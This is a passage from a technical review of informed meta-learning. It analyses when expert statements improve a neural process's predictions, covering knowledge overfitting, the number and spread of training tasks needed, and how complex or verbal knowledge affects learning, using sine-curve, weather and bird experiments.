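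This is consistent with Theorem 1, which applies to the average over the true distribution, not to the worst case. But a network trained on few tasks, much like the doctor, has to learn from a handful of cases what a statement implies.

Neth points out a similar weakness in Good's argument, which assumes that people are certain they will update by Bayes' rule. Someone who is less certain can be rationally required to refuse free information, even if they would have updated correctly. An operator who doubts that a network will interpret a statement correctly has the same reason to withhold it.

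**New tasks come from the same process.** The theorem averages over the distribution from which the learner computed its posterior. Suppose B and C swap frequencies in the example, so that B now has probability 0.1 and C has 0.3, but the learner keeps its old prior. The average log loss is then 0.441 without the statement and 0.445 with it, so the gain has disappeared. The expert's statements are still true and mean the same thing. Only the mix of functions has changed, as it does when training tasks contain a correlation that later tasks lack.

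### Why the expert need not be truthful

The proof does not assume that K is true. An expert who always gave the opposite of the right answer would provide the same information as one who was always right, and an ideal learner that accounted for the reversal would predict equally well. If the expert gave the wrong answer at random one time in ten, the average log loss would be 0.39, still well below 0.61. In the worst case, the expert would answer by coin toss and the predictions would stay the same.

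In Neth's example, a stranger at the racetrack tells a gambler which horse is likely to win. The gambler learns only what the stranger said, not which horse is likely to win. The stranger may be lying or clueless, and a good Bayesian takes that into account. False statements are dangerous when the learner does not expect them. A learner whose experts had always been truthful would respond to "the function is A" by giving y = 1 a probability of 1. If the function were B, its log loss would be infinite.

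Kobalczyk and van der Schaar need the knowledge to be true so that people can steer the model, not because the theorem requires it. A model trained on consistently reversed statements would satisfy the theorem and score well on new tasks with reversed statements, but an expert who typed "oscillates slowly" to get slow curves would get fast ones. A good average score on tasks with the same kind of statement as in training is therefore weak evidence that an outside expert could steer the model.

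### When knowledge gives a real gain

The theorem allows a gain of zero. For the ideal learner, the gain equals the conditional mutual information

I(y; K | x, D_C) = E[ H(y|x,D_C) ] − E[ H(y|x,D_C,K) ]

which is the average amount by which the statement reduces uncertainty about y once the data are known. In the example it is 0.61 − 0.22 = 0.39.

*Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) gives a reason to measure the value of knowledge by mutual information. The paper defines the benefit of extra information as the drop in the lowest achievable expected loss. It requires that this benefit never increase when the outcome is replaced with a summary that keeps everything the extra information reveals about the outcome. For outcomes with three or more possible values, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant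 factor, though other measures also qualify for yes-or-no outcomes.

The gain is positive if the statement changes the prediction for at least some datasets that can occur. Some true statements fail this test. For example, knowing that the output stays under 5 for inputs below zero may not change the prediction at x = 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore suggest averaging the gain over inputs, so that knowledge counts as informative if it helps somewhere in the range.

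Noise can also make a statement nearly worthless. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show this by rewriting the gain without context data as

I(y; K | x) = I(f; K) − E[ I(f; K | x, y) ]

The gain in predicting y is the information the statement gives about the function, minus the information it would still give someone who had already seen y. In the example, the expert's answer gives 0.67 of information about the function but only 0.39 about y, because seeing y does not distinguish A from C. If noise flipped y in 40% of cases, the answer would give just as much information about the function, but the gain in predicting y would shrink to 0.01.

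To prove that the gain is strictly positive, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that the expert's statement is informative when there are no context data (I(y; K | x) > 0). This assumption does not guarantee a gain once data are present. For example, if the expert reveals the curve's value at x = 0 and the dataset always contains a noiseless measurement there, the statement adds nothing.

The proof avoids this problem by separating the tasks that have no context data from the rest. In tasks without data, the assumption gives a strict gain. In the others, knowledge does no harm on average, so the total gain is positive. The sine experiment includes enough tasks without data for the proof to apply, since the number of context points is drawn uniformly from 0 to 10 and about one task in eleven has none. The proof does not establish that knowledge helps in any of the other tasks. Establishing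 that would require showing directly that I(y; K | x, D_C) is positive for their datasets. It probably is for b, the speed of oscillation, in the sine experiment, because a few noisy points often leave b uncertain.

### The condition for a trained model

A trained network's expected log loss is the entropy of the ideal prediction plus the average KL divergence from the ideal prediction to the network's own. Call this divergence ε_K for a network that uses the statement and ε₀ for the uninformed baseline:

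informed loss = E[ H(y|x,D_C,K) ] + ε_K

uninformed loss = E[ H(y|x,D_C) ] + ε₀

Subtracting the informed loss from the uninformed loss gives the benefit of knowledge in practice:

benefit = I(y; K | x, D_C) − (ε_K − ε₀)

Knowledge helps a trained model only if the information it adds about the output exceeds the extra error from learning to use it. Theorem 1 guarantees only that this information is not negative. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) derives the same information term for robots, as the value of knowing the goal when predicting demonstrated actions. The paper warns that its result is not a theorem about finite models or about whether the robot succeeds.

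The three functions show how the benefit can turn negative. Suppose a network has seen four training tasks with the statement "not A", and the function was B in all of them, which happens about one time in three. The network could conclude that "not A" means y = 0. If it gives y = 1 a probability of 2% instead of the correct 25%, and is otherwise exact, its added error is 0.17. This is less than the 0.39 that the information is worth, so the statement still helps. If the network learns the same wrong meaning but is more confident, giving y = 1 a probability of only 0.1%, the added error is 0.47 and the statement does more harm than good.

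The added error can also be negative. For example, if the gain from b partly makes up for the INP's poor use of its data, the benefit may exceed the information in the statement.

Two theoretical results suggest what determines the size of these errors, although neither includes expert statements. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, use squared error, and separate a network's distance from the ideal Bayesian prediction from the uncertainty that no network can remove. Their network averages its encoded data points and passes the result to a decoder, much as a neural process does. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its expected distance from the ideal is at most

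m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N

where N is the number of training tasks, p the number of examples in each, m the number of features the network learns, d the number of values in each example, and α a measure of how smoothly the ideal prediction varies with the data. More examples per task reduce only m/(pN). The term 1/N shrinks only with more tasks, so a few richly documented tasks are no substitute for many.

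In experiments with a GPT-2-style network, Wakayama and Suzuki found that a formula combining N and p explained 91% of the variation in the measured distance, compared with 3% for N alone and 2% for p alone. They also give an upper limit on how much the distance can grow when the inputs change, but that result assumes the mix of tasks stays the same, so it doesn't cover a case like the exchange of B and C.

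Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, study the difference between a meta-learner's loss on its training tasks and on new ones. When each task has separate data for learning and for evaluation, as in MAML, the average difference is at most

√( 2σ² · I(U; Z) / N )

Here U is what the meta-learner has learned, I(U; Z) is the information U contains about the particular training data Z, and σ² reflects how much the loss varies. With σ = 1 and I(U; Z) = 2, the limit is 0.2 for 100 tasks and 0.4 for 25. A model that must also learn what statements mean probably has to extract more information from its training tasks, and would then need more tasks to keep the same limit. Because this is only an upper limit, it gives a reason to expect that informed models need more tasks but does not prove it.

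Expert knowledge can fail to meet this condition because it adds too much error or provides too little information. Training on too few tasks increases the added error without making the statements less informative, and with only 25 tasks the INP did worse than its uninformed baseline. More complex knowledge also increases the added error, because the model must learn more meanings from the same tasks. Vague wording can reduce the information, since a vague statement rules out fewer functions.

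Spurious correlations affect both terms. If steep curves always oscillate quickly in training, a statement about the slope also gives information about the oscillation, so it is more informative than it will be on new tasks without the correlation. A model that still infers the oscillation from the slope on those tasks also makes larger errors.

A model that ignores the expert's statement but otherwise predicts ideally gains no benefit from it, because the model's added error exactly equals the information the statement would have provided. Training can produce such a model if the context data already determine the answers in the training tasks. The statement then adds almost no information during training, so learning to use it barely reduces the loss, even if it would be valuable on later tasks.

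## How many training tasks a model needs, and how varied

The extra error a model makes in using an expert's statement depends heavily on how many tasks it learned from. On the sine curves, the INP needed somewhere between 25 and 50 tasks. Other models, learning to use other kinds of instruction or example, have needed hundreds or tens of thousands. Some have failed on new tasks even with an unlimited supply of training tasks, because the training tasks were too similar to each other.

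### Why the sample size is the number of tasks

Each sine task has 100 target points, so 25 tasks contain 2,500. But all the points in a task lie on one curve, with one value of b. If the expert reveals b every time, the model has only 25 pairs of a statement and a curve from which to learn what "b = 3" means. Measuring each curve at a million points would show its shape more exactly but add no pairs. Similarly, someone learning what forecasters mean by "a mild winter" needs many winters with forecasts, and even hourly temperatures from one winter would not be enough.

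*A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) treats each task as one draw from a prior over functions, so an estimate of that prior from 25 tasks has a sample size of 25.

Baxter worked out what follows for a learner that draws N tasks and then n examples of each. From these it chooses a hypothesis space, the set of functions it will consider for every later task. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new tasks exceeds the average on the training tasks by no more than ε, provided there are enough examples of each task and

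N ≥ (256/ε²) · log(8C/δ)

where C measures how many substantially different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from. (N must also be at least 64/ε².) As in Wakayama and Suzuki's limit, extra examples of each task cannot make up for missing tasks.

Extra tasks can partly make up for missing examples, however. For networks that learn features shared by all tasks, the examples needed per task grow in proportion to

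A + B/N

where A is the number needed if the right features are already known, and B measures how many sets of features are possible. With A = 10 and B = 1,000, and ignoring constants, a single task would take 1,010 examples, while 100 tasks would take 20 each.

The condition on N is far too conservative to use for planning. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 100, it requires about 248,000 tasks. It also applies only to the average loss over new tasks. If that average is 0.05, as many as one new task in ten could still have a loss of 0.5.

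### What a statement costs to learn

Baxter's learner receives no statements. The closest theory for one that does comes from Denevi, Pontil and Ciliberto (2020), in *The Advantage of Conditional Meta-Learning for Biased Regularization and Fine-Tuning*. In their setting, every task is a linear function with weights w, and it comes with side information s, which could be a description. The learner turns s into a first guess τ(s) at the weights. It then fits the task's data, with a penalty for moving away from the guess:

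(λ/2) · ‖w − τ(s)‖²

Training on many tasks teaches it the mapping τ. Up to a constant, its expected error above the best possible is at most

2V/√n + Q/√N

V is the typical distance between the guess and the true weights, and Q reflects the size of the mapping. Side information reduces V by improving the guesses, but increases Q because there is more to learn. Only more tasks can reduce the second term.

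One of their examples shows when side information is worth this cost. The weights have 20 components and scatter around a circle of radius 8, and s gives the position on the circle. With s, V is about 4.5 and Q is 16. Without it, V is about 9.2 and Q is zero, because the best single guess is the centre of the circle, where the learner starts. With 20 examples per task, the limits are:

| Training tasks | With side information | Without |
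|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| 59 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 480 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

By this measure, the side information begins to help at about 59 tasks. The measure compares upper limits on the errors, so the side information may actually begin to help with fewer tasks. When Denevi and colleagues ran the experiment with a pool of 480 tasks, the learner with side information did much better than the one without, which did no better than learning every task from scratch. In another experiment, where all the tasks clustered around a single point, the side information made no difference.

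### Knowledge overfitting

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated their sine experiment with 25, 50, 75, 100, 200 and 1,000 training tasks. For each number they trained an INP and an uninformed baseline, and they tested all the models on the same new tasks. The INP beat the baseline with 50 or more training tasks but did worse than it with 25. They call this knowledge overfitting, which means the model has learned a link between statements and data that holds only on its training tasks, so a true statement makes its predictions for new tasks worse.

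A companion experiment gives figures for an INP that only ever learns about b. The gain is the ΔAUC score.

| Training tasks | Gain from knowing b |
|---|---|
| 25 | −8.5% |
| 50 | 39.7% |
| 100 | 79.1% |
| 500 | 83.5% |

Most of the benefit comes from increasing the number of tasks from 25 to 100, and another 400 add only about four points. The crossing point is approximate, because the percentages have no error bars and a different draw of 25 tasks might have given a different result. The crossing point is also at a higher number of tasks when the knowledge is more complex.

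A true statement probably does harm because the INP learns its meaning by averaging over the training tasks that share it. But b can take any value between 0 and 6, so no two tasks have exactly the same value, and the averaging works only if the network treats nearby values alike. If 1,000 tasks all include the value of b, about 33 of them have one within 0.1 of a typical value. The slopes and heights of those tasks differ widely, so the network can learn from them that b carries no information about either.

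With 25 tasks, there is usually one such neighbour or none. The network can then lower its training loss by treating "b = 3.1" as a label for one curve, including its slope and height. Given b = 3.2 on a new task, it would confidently predict much the same curve and score badly. Chance correlations add to the problem. Even when slopes and oscillations are independent, their correlation across 25 tasks is typically about 0.2, positive or negative, compared with 0.03 across 1,000 tasks.

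The uninformed baseline also overfits, and its results on new tasks fell further behind its training results when there were fewer training tasks. But it has to recognise a training task from a few noisy points, which are much harder to memorise as a label than an exact statement.

Good results on the training tasks do not rule out knowledge overfitting. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advise holding back some tasks and comparing the informed model with an uninformed one on those. This is a problem when tasks are scarce, since holding back half of 50 tasks leaves only 25 for training.

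### Thresholds in other settings

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation*, found a much sharper change in a simpler problem. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to apply a replacement rule to a string of letters. For example, the rule aa → bac turns caaba into cbacba. The rule corresponds to the expert's statement, and the string is the input.

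Every training set had one million examples, so more rules meant fewer examples of each. Models trained on 1,000 or more rules always handled new ones, while those trained on fewer than 300 never did, even though they saw more than 3,000 examples of every rule. The change came at around 400 rules, though the paper also gives 500. Since the amount of data stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the number of rules.

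In a second version, some strings did not contain the rule's pattern, and the correct response was to return them unchanged. Models trained on too few rules returned every string unchanged, so they were correct only on strings without the pattern.

Rules that appear rarely in training add little to the number a model effectively learns from. When 1,000 rules appeared in very unequal proportions, accuracy on new rules fell steeply. More than half of the rules each made up less than 0.1% of the examples, so the model was in effect learning from fewer than 500. With 10,000 rules, unequal proportions did not cause such a drop.

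In-context learning, where a network learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, has a third threshold. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear functions of eight inputs, with up to 16 noisy examples of each function. They fixed the number of training functions but generated new examples of them throughout.

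They compared the network with two ideal learners. One assumes that every new task is a copy of a training task. It estimates the weights by averaging those of the N training tasks, giving more influence to tasks that fit the examples:

ŵ = Σ wᵢ · exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the squared error of training task i on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other learner allows for any linear function, with a bell-curve prior over the weights, which leads to a standard method called ridge regression.

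With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first learner, accurate on the training tasks and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it behaved more like ridge regression. The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More examples of the same tasks made the network worse at new tasks below this threshold and better above it.

The first learner achieves the lowest possible training loss, so the network could solve new tasks only because it did not fully optimise for its training tasks. The same should be true of a model that learns from statements, since the best way to fit a fixed list of statements and curves is to look each one up. The theorem that knowledge helps on average assumes a learner whose prior covers all the tasks that can occur, and a network that has memorised its training list lacks such a prior.

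| Setting | Tasks at the change | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| INP, sine curves | 25 to 50 | Statements start to improve on the baseline |
| String rewriting | 300 to 1,000 | The model applies new rules |
| Regression, small transformer | 2,048 to 4,096 | More data per task starts to help on new tasks |
| Regression, larger transformer | 16,384 to 32,768 | The same |

These numbers are not rules of thumb, because they measure different things and depend on the setup. The INP at 50 tasks was judged only against a baseline that also had 50 tasks, whereas the regression threshold marks where a network starts to approach the best possible predictions. The threshold also changes within a single setting. Raventós and colleagues found that it roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of inputs. A stronger penalty on large weights lowered it but made predictions worse overall.

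Adding training tasks can even increase a model's error. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for the error of a simplified transformer on large regression problems, for any mix of training and test tasks. The error falls steadily as training tasks are added if the two mixes match well, but it can rise if they match badly.

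A simpler measure illustrates the mismatch by dividing the variation among test tasks in each direction by the variation among training tasks. For the same test variation, a direction with a tenth as much variation in training counts ten times as much. The full measure also predicted the errors of ordinary transformers, so the number of training tasks is of limited use without some idea of how they resemble the tasks the model will be given later.

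### How wide a range the tasks must cover

To test a change in the tasks, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew b from a normal distribution with mean 2 in training and mean 3 at test, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The models received no context data. As b moved beyond the values common in training, the uninformed model's predictions got worse, while the INP, which received the value of b, kept its advantage. Providing b also greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance.

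This is encouraging, but the shift is mild. The two distributions overlap by about 62%. About 23 of the 1,000 training tasks have b above 4, compared with 16% of test tasks. Perhaps one training task has b above 5, compared with about 2% of test tasks. Most of the test therefore uses curves like those seen in training, in different proportions. The expert also reveals the same quantity that shifted, as a number. A network that has learned what 4.5 and 5 mean can extend the pattern to 5.5, but no such scale links descriptions like "oscillates" and "jumps suddenly".

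String rewriting is a harder test. Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to three kinds of pattern: repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated blocks (abcabc) and mirrored blocks (abccba). Models trained on one kind with many repetitions never handled rules with fewer repetitions. Mixing repeated letters with repeated blocks didn't help. Models trained on all three kinds handled both rules with fewer repetitions and unrestricted rules, but only when they were trained on enough rules. Training on 500 rules was too few, while 5,000 gave high accuracy.

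Models needed fewer rules when their training inputs were more varied. In one comparison, models were each trained on strings that all contained the pattern to be replaced the same number of times, then tested on strings that contained it between 1 and 20 times. With 500 rules, these models got at most 7% of the new cases right. A model trained on strings with five different numbers of occurrences got 62%.

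Training on tasks outside the intended use can help too. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Only-IF*, trained the language model Mistral-7B to apply algebraic rules such as a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b) to longer expressions. In one test, the model had to apply one set of rules to expressions nested more deeply than those in training. Accuracy was highest when some of the fixed training budget went to other rules, but it fell when they took too much of the budget.

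Which tasks a model trains on can matter more than how many. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sets of arithmetic tasks, then gave them 20 examples of a new task, finding the number before a given number. A model trained on eight tasks, including finding the number after a given number, reached 72% accuracy. Without that training task, accuracy fell to 17%.

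A model trained on 16 tasks, including the same eight, reached only 21%, perhaps because it was trained less on each task. Doubling the training raised this to 36%. The results are averages over three runs that varied widely, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 72% and 17%.

#### Angles and subspaces

Linear functions let researchers measure the range of tasks exactly. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each task as a point on a sphere in ten dimensions and drew the training tasks from a cap around one pole. The cap is a small patch at an angle of 15° and the whole sphere at 180°. Each training sequence used a new task, so the number of tasks did not limit training.

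For caps smaller than about 120°, the network did well inside the cap and worse outside it. For larger caps, it did equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisy data, the threshold was about 135°.

The requirement is stricter than these angles suggest. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of it, and one of 135° more than 99%. With a 120° cap, the network still had to extrapolate, because tasks at the opposite pole lie 60° from the nearest training task. But it extrapolated fully only after training on nearly all of the space. It succeeded partially from about 45°.

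Training on a narrow range of tasks also has a benefit. Inside their own caps, the specialised networks needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, a standard method with no preference among linear functions. Their training had given them a strong inductive bias, which helped as long as new tasks fitted it.

Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks each, drawn from caps of different angles. Networks trained on too few tasks failed on all new tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap handled new tasks only within that cap. Networks succeeded on new tasks everywhere only when their training tasks were numerous and widely spread.

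Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, explain some of this extrapolation mathematically. Suppose some training tasks depend only on inputs 1 and 2, and the others only on inputs 2 and 3, so that none combines inputs 1 and 3. They prove that a simplified transformer trained on these tasks can still solve a task that combines inputs 1 and 3, because it lies in the span of the training tasks, meaning that it can be built by scaling and adding them. The model fails on a task that depends on input 4, which lies outside the span. Experiments with GPT-2-style networks gave similar results.

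An ordinary transformer probably needs more than for a new task to lie in the span of its training tasks. Even the tasks in the 15° cap span all ten dimensions, yet the network trained on them failed on tasks outside the cap. In the proof, the training tasks are spread evenly in both directions along each axis, whereas those in a small cap all point roughly the same way.

### Whether new kinds of statement require new kinds of function

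Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a reason to expect a model to struggle when an expert makes a kind of statement that was absent from training. Suppose experts describe functions in the same way before and after training, so that p(K|f) stays the same. Any statement that could describe a common training function would then have appeared in training. If a statement never appeared, the functions it describes must have been missing too, so the model has to handle a new meaning and an unfamiliar function at the same time.

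With unlimited training tasks, this argument is sound. The probability of meeting a statement in training is

p(K) = Σ p(f) · p(K|f)

and it is zero only if the statement fits none of the functions that occur there. With few tasks, a statement can also be missing by chance. One that accompanies 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 of them. It is then new to the model, although the functions it describes are ordinary. More training tasks solve this problem.

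In practice, the assumption about experts may fail first. A new expert might point out that a familiar function is symmetric, when no earlier expert had mentioned symmetry. This changes p(K|f). The model has no training examples showing what the remark means, so it can rely only on what a pretrained text encoder has learned about similar wording.

An unfamiliar function does not always make the model fail, either. The INP handled values of b that were rare or absent in training, and the span result shows how a model can handle a new combination of familiar parts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tested such combinations, using 50 bird species that had not appeared in the INP's training. Given lists of attributes such as wing span and feather colour, but no labelled photographs, the INP picked the right species out of five 87.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Each list was new,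 but its attributes also described the training species. Some of this accuracy may be due to CLIP, the pretrained network that encoded the photographs, because its own training data probably included many of these birds.

None of these experiments involves a property that was completely absent from training, such as a jump at x = 1 for the INP trained on sine curves. That network's input has no way to describe a jump, and even if it did, nothing in its training would connect the description with a jump.

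### Making extra tasks

Designers who have too few real tasks can simulate more. A simulation can produce each function together with a true statement about it, because the program that samples a parameter value, such as b = 3, can also record it. Simulation can also turn a scientific theory into training data.

*Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) turns the theory of efficient coding, which holds that sensory neurons represent their input as efficiently as possible, into a prior over functions. A model built on the theory generates artificial tasks, and data augmentation adds more. The method learns a kernel from these tasks, a formula for how similar the outputs at two inputs should be, which serves as the prior.

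The researchers then used this prior to predict how mouse retinal cells respond to natural scenes, and it outperformed conventional methods that learned only from the recordings. The same framework also estimates from the data how well the theory fits. This check is useful because a model trained on simulations from a wrong theory will learn the theory's mistakes as its inductive bias.

A simulator can supply unlimited training tasks, but those tasks may still cover too narrow a range. Goddard and colleagues' networks had unlimited tasks, and those trained on small caps still failed on tasks outside them. Similarly, if a simulator never produces a sudden jump, a model can't learn from it what an expert means by one, no matter how many tasks it generates.

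Language models can write the statements, as GPT-4 did in the weather experiment. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that GPT-4's forecasts improved the INP's predictions by 22.2% on the ΔAUC score, almost as much as the 24.6% from the day's exact minimum and maximum. Generated text can therefore provide useful knowledge, at least when the language model is given the true values.

This method adds statements to existing data without creating new functions. Ten forecasts for the same day would give the model ten descriptions of one temperature curve. That could help it cope with different wording, but the number of curves would stay the same, and so would the risk that the model ties a forecast to the peculiarities of a single day.

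A language model can also write the text for training examples while a program computes the correct answers. For a harder version of string rewriting, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing given words. A program could then encrypt those words with a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. They trained the language model Llama 2 on 40,000 such examples. Again, the model learned to handle new rules only when it trained on a large enough variety of them. With too few, it succeeded only on sentences that needed no change.

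When no program can check the answers, quality becomes the main concern. Zhang and colleagues note that instruction sets written by language models are larger than those written by people, but less accurate. If one language model writes every statement, it may also make the same mistake in all of them, and generating more tasks will not average it out.

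## How complex or loosely worded knowledge makes learning harder

The number of training tasks a model needs also depends on what experts might tell it. If they only mention how fast a curve oscillates, the model has one kind of statement to learn, but if they may also mention its slope or height, it has to learn three kinds from the same tasks and distinguish between them. Ordinary sentences make learning harder still, because people word the same fact in many ways.

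### Complexity, informativeness and length

Knowledge complexity is the number of separate meanings a model must learn to tell apart across all the statements it receives, so a single statement has no complexity of its own. "b = 3.1" and "b = 3.2" are points on one scale, which a network can learn as a whole if it treats nearby values alike. "a = 0.5" belongs to another scale, which the network has to learn separately.

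Informativeness is how far the statements narrow down the prediction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compare two ways in which experts might describe the same functions. One is more informative at an input x if it leaves a lower average entropy,

E[ H(y|x,D_C,K) ]

and they show that an ideal learner's predictions are then closer to the true distribution. Complexity plays no part in this result, because the ideal learner already knows what every statement means. A trained network does not. In the formula for the practical benefit of knowledge, I(y; K | x, D_C) − (ε_K − ε₀), more informative statements raise the first term, while more complex ones tend to raise the network's error, ε_K.

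The informativeness and complexity of expert statements can change independently. Suppose half the experts give the speed of oscillation, b = 3, and the other half give the length of one wave, 2π/b, which is about 2.1. An ideal learner can work out b from either, so the statements are as informative as if every expert gave b, but a network now has two codes to learn. If all the experts instead rounded b to the nearest whole number, the statements would be less informative but no more complex.

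The length of a text is a poor guide to how complex or loosely worded it is. One forecast that GPT-4 wrote for the weather experiment ends with "so bundle up if you're heading out", which adds no information about the temperature.

The knowledge used in training needs some complexity. If every training curve came with the statement "oscillates slowly", a model couldn't learn what "oscillates quickly" means. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore want training statements that differ in meaning, and expect the number of tasks needed to grow with the range of meanings.

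### Three models that learned different statements

To test this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained three versions of the INP on the sine curves. In each training task, the statement revealed one parameter. One model always received b, another received a or b at random, and the third received a, b or c at random. At test time, all three received b on the same 500 new tasks, so the statements were equally informative for each model. The models differed only in the kinds of statement they had learned to interpret.

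The model that only receives b can ignore the marker in its input because the marker is always the same. For the other two models, the number's meaning depends on the marker. For example, 0.5 means a moderate upward slope after a's marker, but after b's marker it means a wave so slow that it looks almost straight between −2 and 2.

The table gives each model's gain on the ΔAUC score over an uninformed baseline trained on the same number of tasks.

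| Training tasks | Learned b only | Learned a or b | Learned a, b or c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −8.5% | −18.7% | −5.6% |
| 50 | 39.7% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| 75 | 44.8% | 22.4% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 79.1% | 54.7% | 26.5% |
| 200 | 64.5% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 83.5% | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | 81.7% | 65.3% | 71.8% |

With 100 tasks, the gain falls by roughly 25 points for each additional parameter the model learns. The model that learned all three needed 500 tasks before its gain passed 50%, while the model that learned only b had passed 50% by 100 tasks. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also compare the raw scores, where the difference looks smaller. The b-only model with 75 tasks predicted about as well as the three-parameter model with 100.

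The model that learns only b has a fairly secure advantage, since its gain is the highest at every size from 50 tasks up. The evidence that three parameters are harder than two is much weaker, because the two-parameter model did better than the three-parameter model at only four of the seven sizes, and worse at 25, 50 and 1,000 tasks. At 25 tasks all three gains are negative, an effect called knowledge overfitting, so the ranking there shows only which models the statements harmed more.

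The table has no error bars, and the row for 200 tasks suggests that chance strongly affects the results. All three models gained less with 200 tasks than with 100. They share a baseline, so an unusually good baseline at 200 tasks would lower all three gains, and an unrepresentative sample of 200 curves might do the same. If chance can change the simplest model's gain by 15 points, a difference of 6 or 7 points between the other two is weak evidence that one is better.

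With plenty of tasks, complexity may no longer make learning harder. The INP in the main sine experiment also had 1,000 tasks, and it learned to interpret all three parameters, singly and in pairs. Its gain from b was roughly 88%, slightly more than that of the model given only b. The baselines differ a little, since the 88% compares the INP with itself when the statement is withheld, but there is no sign that the added complexity reduced the gain.

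Part of the loss may occur simply because the three-parameter model has seen fewer examples of b, not because it confuses b with a and c. If each task keeps the statement it started with, the model receives b in only about a third of its tasks.

Results are mixed when we compare models that received b about equally often. The two-parameter model with 100 tasks received b in about 50 of them and gained 54.7%, against 39.7% for the b-only model with 50 tasks. But with 1,000 tasks, about 500 of them with b, it gained 65.3%, against 83.5% for the b-only model with 500. These comparisons also involve different baselines. A cleaner experiment would fix the number of tasks that reveal b and add tasks that reveal something else.

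The distinction matters less to a system's designer. When experts can mention more properties, they will mention each one less often, so the designer needs more tasks in either case.

### Forecasts in numbers and in words

The weather experiment replaced the sine curves with real temperatures. Each task was one day of readings that the U.S. Climate Reference Network took every five minutes in Alaska. There were 507 days for training and 110 for testing. The context points were at most ten of the day's earliest readings, so the model had to extrapolate to the rest of the day.

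Kobalczyk and van der Schaar gave one INP the day's minimum and maximum temperatures as two numbers, and gave another a two-sentence forecast for the day written by GPT-4. The table shows how much each improved on uninformed predictions. The standard errors are 1.8 and 3.0 points without context data, and at most 1.4 points with it.

| Context points | Minimum and maximum | Written forecast |
|---|---|---|
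| 0 | 63.5% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 21.1% | 17.3% |
| 3 | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The text of the published paper gives different gains for predictions without context data, 57.7% for the numbers and 48.1% for the forecasts. These are almost certainly left over from an earlier version, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Informed Meta-Learning* (2024), whose table contains both figures.

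The discrepancy affects the conclusion. In the earlier version, the numbers beat the forecasts at every amount of data and scored 23.0% to 17.0% on ΔAUC, a gap much larger than chance would explain. In the published version, the overall scores are 24.6% and 22.2%, a gap that could be chance. The earlier results suggest that a model uses sentences noticeably less well than numbers, but the published results suggest that it hardly matters which the model is given.

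Even if models did equally well with the forecasts and with the two numbers, this would not show that sentences are as easy to learn from, because the forecasts contain different information. One gives a low of −8.9 °C in the late morning, a high of 1.6 °C in the late afternoon and a temperature of −3.1 °C at midnight. A model that made full use of this should beat one given only the minimum and maximum. Another forecast describes a day that gets steadily colder until midnight but omits the starting temperature, which was the maximum. Some forecasts also round to whole degrees, which may be why exact numbers still helped more at ten context points.

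One could isolate the effect of wording by comparing a sentence that gives only the minimum and maximum with the same two numbers alone. Varying the number of training days, as in the sine experiments, would also help show whether the model needs more days to learn from sentences than from numbers.

#### Why the curves can break the stated limits

A minimum and a maximum should be strict limits, but the INP's curves sometimes go beyond them. Nothing in the decoder stops the predicted mean from rising above the maximum. The only penalty during training is a lower log-likelihood, and for a small overshoot the penalty is small. If the predicted spread is 1 °C and the true temperature is exactly at the maximum, a mean 0.5 °C too high lowers the log-likelihood by 0.125. A normal distribution also gives some probability to temperatures outside the limits, wherever its mean is.

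An engineer could keep the mean within the limits by building them into the output:

T(t) = T_min + (T_max − T_min) · s(g(t))

Here g(t) is the network's unrestricted output at time t, and s is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The engineer can write this formula because the two numbers have a known meaning. If the forecast were in words, someone would first have to extract the limits from the text, and some of the forecasts do not contain both.

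### Birds described in three ways

The bird experiment shows a much larger difference between kinds of description, although wording is probably not the main reason. It used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 100 species for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. In each task the INP had to sort photographs into five species, given zero to ten labelled photographs of each as context data. The expert knowledge described these five species.

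A pretrained network, CLIP, turns each photograph into a vector x. The INP's decoder produces one vector of weights, w_j, for each species, and the probability of species j is

p(j | x) = exp(−w_j · x) / Σ exp(−w_i · x)

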